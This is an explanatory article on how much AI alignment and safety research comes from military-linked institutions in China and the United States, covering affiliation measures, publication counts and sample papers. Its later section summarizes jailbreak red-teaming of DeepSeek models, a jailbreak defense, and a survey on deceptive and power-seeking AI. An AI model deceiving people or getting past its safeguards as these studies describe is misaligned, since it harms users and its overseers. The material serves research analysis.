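# AI Alignment Research from Military-Linked Institutions and the Rules on Working with Them

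## What counts as a defense-affiliated institution, and what counts as alignment research?

AI alignment research aims to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Companies and civilian universities do most of it, but some comes from military academies, defense laboratories and universities that serve a national defense industry, in China, the United States and elsewhere. AI research is often dual-use, meaning it has civilian and military uses, and governments restrict outsiders' dealings with some of these institutions through export controls, sanctions, visa rules and conditions on research grants. Academic publishers also have their own policies. China's defense-linked universities, and the American rules aimed at them, have drawn most of the attention. The usual argument for such rules is harder to apply to safety research, because a country may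 be better off if its rival's AI systems also behave as intended.

A defense-affiliated institution is a university or laboratory run by a military, supervised by a defense ministry or defense-industry agency, or funded largely by defense work. The definition covers institutions that otherwise have little in common.

### Degrees of affiliation

Some institutions are part of the armed forces. According to Murphy's *The Seven Sons of National Defense* (2024), a Harvard Kennedy School paper, China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) reports to the Central Military Commission, which commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA). In the United States, the Naval Postgraduate School calls itself "a Naval command with a defense graduate university mission". It runs master's and doctoral programs as other universities do, and a quarter of its sponsored research in 2020 was classified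 or restricted.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, in Lexington, Massachusetts, has a military purpose but is staffed by university employees. It began after the Air Force asked MIT in 1949 for a defense against Soviet bombers, and MIT still operates it at cost. MIT (2025) announced that the Air Force had renewed the contract for five years, with an option for five more. According to MIT's *Lincoln Laboratory*, about 4,500 MIT employees work there, and the Defense Department supplies 90% of the funding.

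Ordinary American universities take defense money too. *Table 24. Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures*, from NCSES, the US government's statistics center for science and engineering, reports $10.2 billion in Pentagon-financed research at universities in fiscal 2024, including $1.15 billion in computer and information sciences. Carnegie Mellon, a civilian university, spent $60 million of Pentagon money on computing research that year, while the Naval Postgraduate School spent $7 million. MIT spent $33 million, which doesn't include Lincoln Laboratory because NCSES's *FY 2025 HERD Standard Form Questionnaire* excludes federally funded research centers.

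So the institution with the closest military tie does not necessarily do the most military-funded computing research. The purpose of research also can't be inferred from its funder alone. $1.85 billion of the Pentagon total went to the life sciences, including nearly all of the $51 million at the University of California, San Francisco.

### The Seven Sons of National Defense

Seven Chinese universities fall between military academies and ordinary civilian universities: Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, Nanjing University of Science and Technology, and Northwestern Polytechnical University (NPU). None belongs to the PLA, but all seven are on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of organizations that exporters need a license to send controlled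 items to.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) supervises the seven universities, though many English-language accounts wrongly name SASTIND, the State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense, which is China's defense-industry agency. Murphy checked the Chinese primary sources and found only one that named SASTIND; the rest named MIIT. MIIT sits above SASTIND and has separate deputy ministers for SASTIND and for relations with universities. *Universities and the Chinese Defense Technology Workforce*, published by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, originally made the same mistake, which CSET corrected in March 2024. MIIT has substantial influence over the seven. It funds them, helps choose their presidents and party secretaries, and sends officials to their leadership meetings.

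Murphy finds the seven hard to classify because MIIT oversees the defense industry but also regulates telecommunications, software and electronics manufacturing. MIIT has universities under it because China copied the Soviet model after 1949, which also gave the ministries of agriculture, health and finance their own universities. A reform in 1999 ended most of these ties, but China Foreign Affairs University, for example, still reports to the foreign ministry. Reporting to a ministry other than education is therefore weak evidence that a Chinese university has military ties.

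The seven universities' defense work is stronger evidence. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a Canberra think tank, argued in its 2019 report *The China Defence Universities Tracker* that they are more accurately described as "defence universities" than as civilian ones. About half of their research spending goes to defense, hundreds of their scientists sit on PLA advisory committees, and all seven hold credentials for top-secret weapons work. NPU claims on its English website to have given "strong support for the development of weaponry and equipment".

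Murphy accepts that working with the seven carries a heightened risk, but thinks universities should still consider the particular project, person and field before deciding. The spending figures are compatible with this view, because if half of a university's research money goes to defense, a label for the whole university doesn't show whether that half pays for a given laboratory.

Defense affiliation is harder to judge outside the seven. ASPI identified 101 agreements since 1999 under which SASTIND or its predecessor "jointly constructs" 61 universities that other agencies supervise. These include Tsinghua and Peking University, where several of China's best-known AI safety groups work. The agreements bring money for defense laboratories and defense-related fields of study. Murphy notes that joint construction began as a general education reform with no exclusive link to defense, and that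 the ministries of agriculture and health have signed such agreements too. An agreement alone is therefore weaker evidence of defense affiliation than the laboratories that came with it.

The University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, in Chengdu, is an in-between case. It is not one of today's Seven Sons, though its predecessor was one of the original seven in 1961. A state-owned military electronics company has helped supervise it since 2006. It has at least seven defense laboratories, and 16.4% of its graduates who found work in 2017 went into the defense sector.

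### Measuring affiliation

Graduates' first jobs are one measure of a university's defense ties that does not depend on organization charts. CSET used 2019 employment data from 45 elite Chinese universities to count the graduates that state-owned defense companies hired directly. It found about 6,000 from 29 universities, and three quarters of these graduates came from the Seven Sons. The companies hired far more people with advanced degrees than with bachelor's degrees.

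Estimates of how many Seven Sons graduates take defense jobs depend heavily on what counts as a defense job. CSET's figures imply about 4,500 a year, while ASPI's 2019 report put the number at more than 10,000, using a broader category of employment in the "defence research sector". Job counts also measure where students go, which may have little to do with what their professors publish. CSET found that the vast majority of Chinese civilian universities have at least some connection to the defense industry, so a rule against any connection would exclude nearly all of them.

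Research funding allows a rough comparison across countries. For the American universities in the table, the defense share is the Pentagon-financed spending in Table 24 divided by the total in NCSES's *Table 14. Higher education R&D expenditures*.

| Institution | Defense share | What the share measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Lincoln Laboratory | 90% | Defense Department money in all funding | MIT |
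| Beihang University | about 60% | Defense research in the research budget | *The China Defence Universities Tracker* |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | 52% | Defense research in the research budget, 2018 | *The China Defence Universities Tracker* |
| Johns Hopkins University | 44% | Pentagon-financed research in all research, fiscal 2024 | NCSES |
| All US universities surveyed | 9% | Pentagon-financed research in all research, fiscal 2024 | NCSES |
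| University of Michigan | 4% | Pentagon-financed research in all research, fiscal 2024 | NCSES |

The Chinese figures are sorted by the purpose of the research and the American ones by its funder, so small differences between them are not meaningful. Johns Hopkins ranks so high because its total includes the Applied Physics Laboratory, a large defense laboratory that the university runs. Whether Johns Hopkins "lives largely on defense work" depends on whether one counts that laboratory as part of the university. Michigan is clearly outside the definition, even though some of its research groups may depend on Pentagon grants.

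Many universities and governments that screen Chinese partners rely on ASPI's online tracker, which began in 2019 with 159 entries and now has more than 180. *The 2025 expansion* (2025) explains that ASPI's analysts rate each institution low, medium, high or very high risk by how close it is to China's military and security services. They consider the number of defense laboratories and defense research topics, partnerships with defense companies, the type of agency that supervises the institution, and known cases of espionage or other misconduct. They also add factors case by case. Shanghai University's high-risk rating, for example, rests partly on its links to China's territorial ambitions in the South and East China seas, a more political than military consideration.

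ASPI says the tracker is "not a blacklist", and it leaves out a lot. The Chinese Academy of Sciences has no rating, and neither do its institutes, including the Institute of Automation, which does AI research. The tracker also omits the hundreds or thousands of subsidiaries of the big defense companies, private military suppliers, and profiles of individual scientists. Each rating covers a whole university, so a mathematician and a missile engineer at Beihang share one. Outsiders cannot easily recompute the ratings because ASPI asks readers to get in touch for details of the matrix behind them. The tracker is also now behind a paywall, according to ASPI's *Frequently asked questions*. The US State Department helped fund the 2019 version, which does not make the ratings wrong but is relevant when American officials cite them.

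One alternative is to list laboratories instead of universities. CRSI (2026) compiled a list of China's defense key laboratories and their international collaborations as part of a critique of US research security policy, the rules meant to stop foreign governments from exploiting open research. Such a list can include one laboratory at Peking University without including the whole university. But keeping it accurate requires constant investigation. In 2019, ASPI found more than 160 defense laboratories inside civilian universities, many with English names that hid the connection. For instance, laboratories that the education ministry approves for defense research usually appear in English as "B-category" ministry laboratories or with no qualifier.

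### Alignment, safety and security

Alignment is one part of AI safety research, which also includes robustness (keeping a system reliable when its inputs are unusual or hostile), interpretability (explaining what happens inside a model), evaluation of dangerous abilities, and safeguards against misuse.

Definitions of alignment differ. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a survey by the Beijing-based organization Concordia AI, defines it as "controlling propensities of AI systems and making AI's actions beneficial to society". Benefiting society is a stricter standard than doing what the designer intends. A targeting system that reliably does what its commander wants meets the intent standard, but people on the other side of the war are unlikely to consider it beneficial. Intent is the more workable standard for military research because it doesn't require agreement on which society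 should benefit.

Concordia AI's categories can look odd to a newcomer. It files "unlearning", which means removing particular knowledge from a trained model, under alignment. It puts backdoor attacks, in which a hidden trigger makes a model misbehave, under robustness, and tests for "power-seeking" under monitoring.

English also separates safety from security. AI safety means protecting people from harm that an AI system may cause, by accident or through misuse. AI security means protecting the system itself from attack, such as theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves). Chinese uses one term, 人工智能安全, for both, and Concordia AI translates it as "AI safety/security" where the meaning is unclear. Some topics count as both in any language, such as a model's resistance to inputs that an attacker has designed to fool it.

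A search of Chinese publications for 人工智能安全 will therefore return work on data protection and content filtering as well as alignment. Concordia AI found that Chinese industry associations with projects on the subject focused mostly on content and data security. An institute with the phrase in its name may do no alignment research.

Concordia AI narrowed its survey further by leaving out lethal autonomous weapons and counting only papers on frontier AI, which it defined as large general-purpose models and models for scientific research. This makes the category cleaner, but it excludes work on making weapons reliable and on testing whether small image-recognition models can be fooled, both of which one would expect from a defense laboratory. Such choices of scope alone can make estimates of how much safety research comes from military-linked institutions differ widely.

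### Forms of engagement

"Working with" a defense-affiliated institution can mean at least seven things, and different rules govern them:

- reading and citing its published papers, which sends nothing back to the authors;
- reviewing its papers for a journal or conference, which gives the authors comments and sometimes substantial technical help;
- co-authoring, which usually means months of exchanged drafts and ideas before anything is public;
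- hosting a visitor, who may see unpublished work (US law can treat this as a "deemed export", a release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country that counts as an export to that person's home country);
- sharing unpublished code or model weights, which the recipient can put to use at once;
- providing computing power, with which a partner can train or run models of its own;
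- funding, which may pay for work that the funder never sees.

Much of American policy depends on whether researchers intend to publish. Under a 1985 Reagan administration directive, which Murphy describes as still the main basis of US policy on academic science, "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". The same alignment method may therefore be shared freely as a journal article but need a license as an unreleased program. Projects seldom stay within one form of engagement. Two groups that plan only to write a paper together will often also share a code repository, exchange a doctoral student and run their experiments on whichever partner's computers are free.

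## How much AI safety research comes from these institutions?

No one appears to have published a figure for the share of AI safety research that comes from defense-affiliated institutions. Several organizations count safety papers by country, and some name the leading universities or research groups, but none sorts the papers by whether their authors' institutions have military ties. Based on these counts, the Seven Sons together produced at most about 4% of English-language AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024, and perhaps closer to 1%. Neither number covers Chinese-language papers or classified work. The military-linked share could be much larger if it included papers that the Pentagon paid for at American universities.

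### Limits from the English-language counts

The largest counts come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at CSET. ETO trained a machine learning model to find safety articles in a database of hundreds of millions of scholarly works. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 such articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. Authors at Chinese organizations contributed to 12% of the safety articles. Nine of the ten most prolific organizations were American, and the other, Tsinghua University, ranked fifth.

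Chinese defense-linked universities can't account for more than that 12%, or about 5,400 articles, because all their papers also count as Chinese. The data behind this limit are incomplete, since some articles lack information on where their authors work and ETO leaves out articles published only in Chinese. Still, the actual number is probably far lower, because reaching the limit would require a defense-linked author on every Chinese safety article.

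A newer list of leading organizations on ETO's *AI safety* page, covering 2019 to 2024, gives a tighter limit. Carnegie Mellon is first with 646 articles, followed by Tsinghua with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494. Microsoft is tenth with 326. None of the Seven Sons is in the top ten, so each has at most 326 articles. If all seven had 326, their total would be 2,282, which is a third of China's 6,772 articles and about 4% of the world total. Adding NUDT raises the limit to 2,608, or under 5% of the world total. The real total is almost certainly lower, because all eight universities are unlikely to have matched Microsoft's count.

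The limit is looser for highly cited articles, which ETO defines as the top 10% of each year by citations. Tsinghua leads ETO's ranking with 145, and the tenth-ranked organization has 73. The Seven Sons could therefore have up to 73 each, or 511 together, which is about 9% of the total.

This method fails for the PLA's own universities, because CSET lists 37 of them and 37 times 326 is more than China's whole output. The Chinese Academy of Sciences is a different problem because ASPI's tracker doesn't rate it. It has more safety articles than any of the Seven Sons can have, so counting even some of its institutes as defense-affiliated could change the total more than adding another university would.

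ETO's country shares have also moved a good deal between editions, starting with ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*.

| Period | All safety articles | American share | American articles | Chinese share | Chinese articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | about 12,000 | 12% | about 3,600 |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | about 13,500 | 12% | about 5,400 |
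| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 11,829 | 12% | 6,772 |

In the first two rows, the national article counts are ETO's shares multiplied by its totals. In the last row, ETO gives the national counts, and the total is calculated from them.

Part of the fall in the American share is real, since American output grew 66% from 2019 to 2024 while China's grew 365% and India's 1,481%. But the later edition, which drops 2018 and adds 2024, counts about 1,700 fewer American articles when it should count more. ETO probably changed its data or its classifier between editions. It describes all its figures as estimates and warns that the classifier sometimes flags articles that aren't about safety. A difference of a few percentage points between editions therefore means little, and the 4% limit for the Seven Sons is also approximate.

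### What the defense-linked universities publish

Another way to estimate the share is to start from the universities' own output. CSET counted AI publications on all topics, not only safety, from 2010 to 2020. It searched CNKI, the main database of Chinese-language journals, separately from a collection of mostly English-language work.

The Seven Sons published more AI research than any of the military and police bodies that CSET examined. In 2018 they had 3,781 AI publications in CNKI and 3,802 in a mostly English-language collection outside it. If 2% of those 3,802 were about safety, as in AI research generally, the Seven Sons would have published about 76 safety articles in that collection. ETO counted an average of 7,500 safety articles a year from 2018 to 2023, so 76 would be about 1% of the yearly average.

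That estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. The Seven Sons' AI output was rising, which would push the number up, but ETO found that Chinese authors are less common in safety research than in AI research overall. CSET also counted any paper that matched a list of AI keywords, including papers that apply AI to other problems, so its total may include papers that ETO would not classify as AI research.

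The amount of research from the PLA's own universities is harder to estimate because they publish mainly in Chinese. CSET found more of their AI papers in CNKI than outside it, although their English-language output had grown since 2017. AI made up 19% of their publications in 2020, compared with 16% at the Seven Sons. Across all of China's security forces, 93% of published AI research was in Chinese. Two parts of the PLA that analysts consider central to its AI work, the Strategic Support Force and the Equipment Development Department, had no AI publications outside CNKI.

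If safety papers follow the same pattern, counts of English-language papers miss most of what PLA researchers publish on safety. CSET adds that military staff may publish under other affiliations and that classified work may never appear in public. NUDT's absence from ETO's top ten is therefore only weak evidence about how much safety research it does. The counts are more informative about the Seven Sons, which publish about half their AI work where English-speaking researchers can read it.

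CSET's data also stop in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Very little research on aligning large language models existed then, so a university's AI output through 2020 is a poor guide to whether it works on the subject now.

### More recent conference papers

China's share is much higher in recent conference papers than in ETO's totals. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* used keywords to find "responsible AI" papers at six conferences: AAAI, AIES, FAccT, ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS. The category covers security and safety, fairness, transparency and privacy. China's count rose from 322 papers in 2024 to 812 in 2025, while the United States' count fell from 788 to 394.

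The conferences accepted 1,521 of these papers in 2025, so Chinese authors contributed to 53% of them. By the same reasoning that gave a ceiling of 12% for Chinese defense-linked universities, the ceiling here would be 53%, which is too high to be useful. The Index has no university ranking for these papers that would lower it.

The reversal may overstate how much changed in a year. The American count fell by exactly half while the total rose 19%, and few research fields shrink that fast. A change in how the Index assigned papers to countries could explain part of the drop. Stanford HAI calls the reversal "sharp" but consistent with China's general lead in AI publishing. The United States still has more papers overall from 2019 to 2025.

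"Responsible AI" is also a poor match for safety. Only 641 of the 1,521 papers in 2025 were about security and safety, and the Index doesn't split those by country, so China's share of them could be well above or below 53%.

An August 2026 count focused more narrowly on safety. It used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019 by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 (nine papers) to 6.1% in 2025 and 8.3% in 2026 (999 papers, from ICLR and ICML only). An estimate based mostly on papers from before 2023 therefore describes a much smaller field.

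The count's data on organizations can't be used to calculate the share of papers from defense-linked institutions. The data come from a search for a chosen list of safety organizations, fellowship programs and funders, and only 150 of the 954 papers searched for 2026 had a link to any of them. The other 804 form a single group, which would normally include papers from Beihang as well as papers from ordinary civilian universities.

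### The leading Chinese safety groups

Concordia AI's 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China* names research groups, so readers can check whether any belong to a defense-affiliated university. Concordia AI collected papers on frontier AI safety from April 2023 to May 2024 with substantial contributions from Chinese authors. It then noted the last two or three authors of each paper, who had probably guided the research. A group counted as "key" if at least one of its researchers was among these last authors on at least three papers.

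Eleven groups qualified, down from 13 in the October 2023 edition, when the standard for inclusion was lower. Concordia AI removed five groups that had published too little, merged two at Tsinghua and added four. The text of its slides names ten of the 11. Four are at Tsinghua or Peking University, two at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, one at Fudan University and one at Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory. The other two belong to ByteDance and Microsoft Research Asia. None of the ten is at a Seven Sons or PLA university.

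This is decent evidence that defense-linked universities weren't leading Chinese frontier safety research in early 2024, but it doesn't show that they did none. A university could have produced a dozen papers without appearing on the list if no professor had led three of them. Its researchers could also have contributed to many papers that other groups led. Concordia AI also left out papers on smaller models, where much robustness research is done.

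The result also depends on what counts as a defense affiliation. This count treats Tsinghua, Peking University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University as civilian, although all three have joint-construction agreements with SASTIND, according to ASPI's tracker. If such an agreement were enough, at least six of the ten groups would count as defense-affiliated instead of none. That definition seems too broad, because the agreements cover whole universities and provide no information about these particular groups.

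Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter announced a new edition of the survey on July 14, 2026. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), the new edition lists 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities, and Shanghai AI Lab co-authored about one paper in ten. Concordia AI counted 57 frontier safety papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025 and an average of nearly 15 a month in the half year before May 2024. The list has 17 more groups than in 2024, and EconoTimes doesn't name any of the 28, so one or more could be at a Seven Sons or PLA university. The 2024 finding may therefore no longer hold.

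### Robustness, security and other topics

The amount of research counted as "safety" depends on the definition used. ETO deliberately used a very broad one. The prominent clusters it found include data poisoning (corrupting a model's training data), detecting inputs unlike those a model was trained on, explainable machine learning, algorithmic fairness and gender bias. Its Chinese total averages about 94 articles a month from 2019 to 2024, more than six times the rate at which Concordia AI was finding frontier safety papers in early 2024.

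Specialists disagree on how many AI safety papers are published. For 2025, Stanford HAI used keywords to identify 641 security and safety papers at six conferences, while the August 2026 count, which used a language model, included 744 safety papers from just three of those conferences.

The defense-affiliated share probably rises when a count includes robustness and security. Militaries have reason to care whether an enemy can fool or corrupt their systems, and much of this research uses the small image-recognition models that Concordia AI excludes. In the August 2026 count, adversarial robustness and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) made up a quarter of all safety papers since 2019, while training models to be aligned made up a fifth. If military-linked researchers mostly work on robustness, their share of alignment research will be smaller than their share of all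 safety research.

A broader definition of AI safety doesn't always raise military-linked institutions' share, because it also includes fairness and bias. Those topics accounted for 462 papers in Stanford HAI's 2025 data, and a weapons-oriented university has less reason to study them. The military-linked share would be highest in a count that included security but left out fairness, but no published count by institution does this.

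### Papers with several institutions

The share also depends on how much credit each author's institution gets. Suppose a professor at Peking University leads a paper with six authors, one of whom is a doctoral student at Beihang. ETO and CSET would count it as a full paper for each university, because their rules require only one author from an institution. Dividing credit equally among the authors would give Beihang one sixth of a paper. Under Concordia AI's rule, Beihang would get no credit unless the student was among the last two or three authors listed.

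Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026), a Chinese news article on an index of AI research, reports that about 60% of AI papers involve more than one institution and 29.9% involve institutions in different countries. The counting rule therefore affects most AI papers, and some papers have authors at both a defense-affiliated university and an American one.

Stanford HAI's figures for 2025 include some papers more than once. The totals for the ten largest contributors add up to 1,811 papers, although the conferences accepted only 1,521. Double counting could also make a "defense-affiliated share" and a "civilian share" add up to well over 100%.

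The best counting rule depends on the purpose. A university's compliance office needs to know whether anyone on a paper works at a restricted institution, so it should count every paper with at least one such author. Someone estimating how much safety research would disappear if those institutions stopped publishing should divide the credit for each paper or look at who led the work. Counting every paper with such a co-author would overstate the loss, since many of those papers would have been written anyway.

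### American defense laboratories and Pentagon funding

Military-run institutions and defense laboratories don't dominate American safety research either. The Naval Postgraduate School isn't in ETO's top ten, so it too has at most 326 articles. MIT is fourth with 452, but it's unclear how many of those come from Lincoln Laboratory. The lab's researchers are MIT employees, so a database may list their papers under either name.

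Counting articles by funder rather than by institution would include many more. Carnegie Mellon, a large recipient of Pentagon money for computing research, is also the largest producer of safety articles in ETO's list. If half of its 646 articles had Pentagon support, Carnegie Mellon alone would have about as many military-funded safety articles as the maximum possible total for either Beihang or Harbin. ETO sorts articles by the authors' organizations, not by funder, so its data don't show the true fraction, which may be far lower.

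Safety papers can be counted by funder, since authors usually thank their funders by name. The August 2026 count searched acknowledgments and found 120 safety papers that credited Open Philanthropy, a large American foundation. A similar search for the Pentagon's research agencies would give a minimum for the share funded by the American military, because it would miss papers whose authors didn't name the funder.

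A comparison between China and the United States has to use the same test for both countries. The Chinese share would look larger than it is if every Beihang paper counted as military-linked, whoever funded it, while American papers counted only if they came from a military-run school. A funding test in China would remove Seven Sons papers without defense funding and add papers from defense laboratories at Tsinghua and other civilian universities. The test would also be harder to apply there, because laboratories' English-language names often conceal their defense role.

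## What do they study, and why do militaries want it?

Five papers from 2025 and 2026 give an idea of what China's defense-linked universities publish on alignment, though they may not be typical. They have authors at Beihang, Harbin Engineering University, NUDT and the PLA's Army Engineering University, and all five are about language models, the technology behind chatbots. Beihang and Harbin Engineering University also do AI work for the PLA under contract. One of Harbin Engineering University's contracts was for mission planning for swarms of underwater drones.

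### Papers on language models

Chang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A survey of LLM alignment*, reviewed research on why language models misunderstand their users. The authors work at Beihang, Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the University of Auckland and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The survey covers three problems: models lose track of long or complicated instructions, misjudge what a user wants when a request is vague or contains an error, and give unstable or unethical answers. The first two are alignment in the narrow sense of doing what the user means. They made a first version publicly available online in February 2025, nearly a year and a half before the journal *Neurocomputing* published the survey.

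*Beyond Intentions* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the paper from the Army Engineering University, is also a survey. It reviews more than 100 papers on misalignment, which it defines as behavior that departs from designers' intentions and human values. This includes factual errors and bias, but also models that deceive people. The survey also summarizes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's six-step argument that AI systems seeking power could disempower humanity by 2070. Only the lead author lists a PLA affiliation, along with one at a civilian engineering college, and the co-authors are all at civilian institutions. The survey shows that at least one researcher at a PLA university takes the literature on losing control of AI seriously, but it isn't evidence that PLA commanders do.

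Beihang researchers led a more detailed study, *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (Ying, Zheng et al., 2025), which tested the safety of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They worked with the AI lab of the security company 360, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. The team wrote 3,100 prompts in Chinese and English and measured how often the models gave unsafe answers. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen to judge the answers, and people checked a sample.

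Across the four categories the team scored, DeepSeek-V3 gave unsafe answers to an average of 9% of the Chinese prompts and 13% of the English ones. For DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, the averages were 22% and 62%. The paper emphasizes an average gap of 21.7 percentage points between the two languages, but nearly all of it comes from R1. V3 did slightly better in English on commercial misconduct, although the paper says English was worse in every category.

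Ying and colleagues blame R1's higher rate on its visible reasoning. Their evidence for this is weak, because R1 and V3 also differ in how DeepSeek trained them, and the team didn't test R1 with its reasoning hidden. The order also reversed on a second set of 1,000 prompts that used jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards. V3 gave unsafe answers to 95% to 100% of the prompts in many categories, while R1 was typically between 80% and 95%. Tencent's Hunyuan averaged only 1.9% on the same prompts, so the jailbreaks were far from unbeatable. (A commercial service may also filter answers outside the model, which would flatter its score.)

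The team found that a model can also get a low score because it is incompetent. DeepSeek's image-and-text model looked fairly safe, but it often replied to harmful image prompts with meaningless strings of characters, which the automatic judge counted as safe. Similarly, a test of a military system could count a targeting program as safe because it caused no civilian casualties, when in fact it never recognized anything.

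The prompts follow a Chinese standard for public AI services, and some of its safety requirements are political. One category covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion of the state and promoting terrorism or ethnic hatred. Another covers unreliable answers in high-security uses such as automated control and critical infrastructure. That category is closest to what a military needs, but the team didn't score it because judging the answers takes specialist knowledge.

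### A training method from NUDT

In *WALKSAFE*, Pan, Tian and colleagues tried to make models safer without making them refuse so often. They argue that a dangerous request often contains harmless parts that a model could still answer usefully. Eight of the nine authors are at NUDT, and the ninth, Minlie Huang, is at Tsinghua. They presented the paper at AAAI-26, a large American AI conference.

Their method first turns each request into a graph, then removes the risky parts:

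1. A language model breaks the request into short statements that link two things, such as "hydrogen, can be, explosive". Each thing is a point in the graph and each relation is a link.
2. Perspective, a Google tool for detecting toxic language, gives every link a risk score *r* between 0 and 1.
3. A program takes random walks through the graph, crossing a link with probability 1 − *r*, and records how often it crosses each one (*f*).
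4. The program deletes the link with the highest *f* × *r*. It repeats this until the request's average risk is below a set fraction of the average for the whole dataset.
5. DeepSeek-R1 answers the cleaned-up request, and the model in training learns from the result.

The graph is meant to catch requests that are dangerous only in combination. A question about hydrogen is harmless, and so is the fact that hydrogen can explode, but together they may suggest that the person asking wants to make a bomb.

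Oddly, though, the deletion rule could remove less dangerous links first. If the program crossed links exactly in proportion to 1 − *r*, a link's score would be *r*(1 − *r*), which is 0.25 for a link with a risk of 0.5 but only 0.09 for one with a risk of 0.9. The rule still seems to help in practice. When the authors replaced the random walks with a simple risk cutoff, all three models they trained became more toxic and less helpful.

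The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and learns from scores. The model writes several answers to the original request and several to the cleaned-up one. Each answer gets a reward *R*, the sum of scores for harmlessness, helpfulness and format. The usual method, called GRPO, rates an answer against others to the same request:

*A* = (*R* − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *μ* is the group's average reward and *σ* its standard deviation. The NUDT version averages this with a second term, which applies the same formula to the difference in reward between answers to the cleaned-up request and answers to the original. This should teach the model to prefer the kind of answer that the cleaned-up request gets.

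The results were good on two of the three models. Training cut the average toxicity score of Meta's Llama-3.2-3B from 11.2 to 3.3 and raised its helpfulness score from −0.1 to 1.4. The toxicity score of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B fell from 16.2 to 6.8, only slightly better than the 7.1 from an existing method. Qwen3-4B's fell from 24.7 to 15.6, but the model remained more toxic than GPT-4o, which scored 10.3 without this training.

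Perspective produced both the risk scores for the training data and the final toxicity scores, so the models may partly have learned to get good scores from Perspective. The tool also checks for insults, threats, profanity and similar language, so a polite answer with working instructions for a bomb could get a low toxicity score.

The acknowledgments list grants from the National Natural Science Foundation of China and a sponsorship program for young scientists, neither of which is military. A count of military-funded papers would therefore miss this one, even though nearly all its authors work for the armed forces. Pan and colleagues had already worked with Huang, of Tsinghua, on a defense against jailbreaks, published at a 2025 conference on language processing.

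*Chain-of-Detection enables robust and efficient jailbreak defense*, by Wu and Zhang at Harbin Engineering University, addresses the same problem. They start from the difficulty of scaling up defenses that change how a model generates text. The paper's other listed institution is a national laboratory for smart farming, which shows how broad the work at a Seven Sons university can be.

### The military case for reliable AI

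Commanders want AI systems that follow orders, fail in predictable ways and resist tampering. Each of these corresponds to a branch of safety research.

Orders are often short and leave a lot unstated, so a system that follows them has to infer what the commander meant. Chang and colleagues review this problem of vague instructions. A drone that misreads an order may do more damage than a chatbot that misreads a question, and there may be no time to correct the mistake.

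Predictable failure matters because soldiers can plan around a known weakness. If a drone's software can estimate how likely it is to be wrong, it can hand uncertain cases to a person. A system that gives no warning of its mistakes is harder to use, even if it is more accurate on average.

Tampering is a bigger worry for a military than for most companies. An enemy will try to corrupt training data, hide from sensors and feed systems false information. Civilian developers face attackers too, but a military can assume that a well-funded opponent is studying its equipment.

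*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 requests for AI-related proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Many were for decision-support software, which the PLA sees as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. This probably gives the PLA a further reason to care about reliability, since an inexperienced officer is less likely to notice when the software's advice is bad.

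In one request, the PLA asked for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Nobody can closely watch 80 aircraft, so most of the checking would have to happen before the flight or inside the software. The PLA also wanted software to recognize camouflaged people and to help missiles tell targets from background clutter. Both tasks depend on robust image or sensor recognition.

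Defensive and offensive work often appear together in these requests. The PLA asked for a system to produce deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos, images or audio. It also asked for a deepfake detector, with four detection models and three benchmark datasets. Detection is a standard safety topic, but the generator's developers could use the same benchmarks to make their fakes harder to detect.

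Probasco and colleagues found that most projects had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. Few contractors could invent a new alignment method in that time, so most are more likely to adapt published methods and existing models. The PLA can therefore benefit from safety research by people who have never dealt with it.

The Pentagon pays for similar research. In 2019 DARPA, its agency for long-range research, announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, a program to develop defenses against inputs designed to fool machine learning systems. Researchers in the program released testing tools in 2021 that anyone can use. DARPA's In the Moment program, announced in 2022, is closer to alignment. It aims to measure whether an algorithm makes decisions as trusted people would when experts disagree about the right answer. One test case is battlefield triage, which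 means deciding which casualties to treat first.

### AI contracts with the PLA

Besides publishing papers, the Chinese universities win AI-related contracts from the PLA. For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices of such contracts awarded in 2023 and 2024. The Seven Sons won 114 of the contracts, and each won at least one. The Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92. Five of those went to its Institute of Automation, including one for algorithms to process audio.

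The contracts were fairly small. Where the notice gave a value, they averaged about $161,000 for research institutions and about $747,000 for state-owned companies. The CSET team concludes that defense universities do applied work for the PLA as well as basic research. Northwestern Polytechnical University, for instance, won nearly $700,000 for "the Design and Verification of a Certain Model Algorithm". Some notices, like this one, include little detail about the work.

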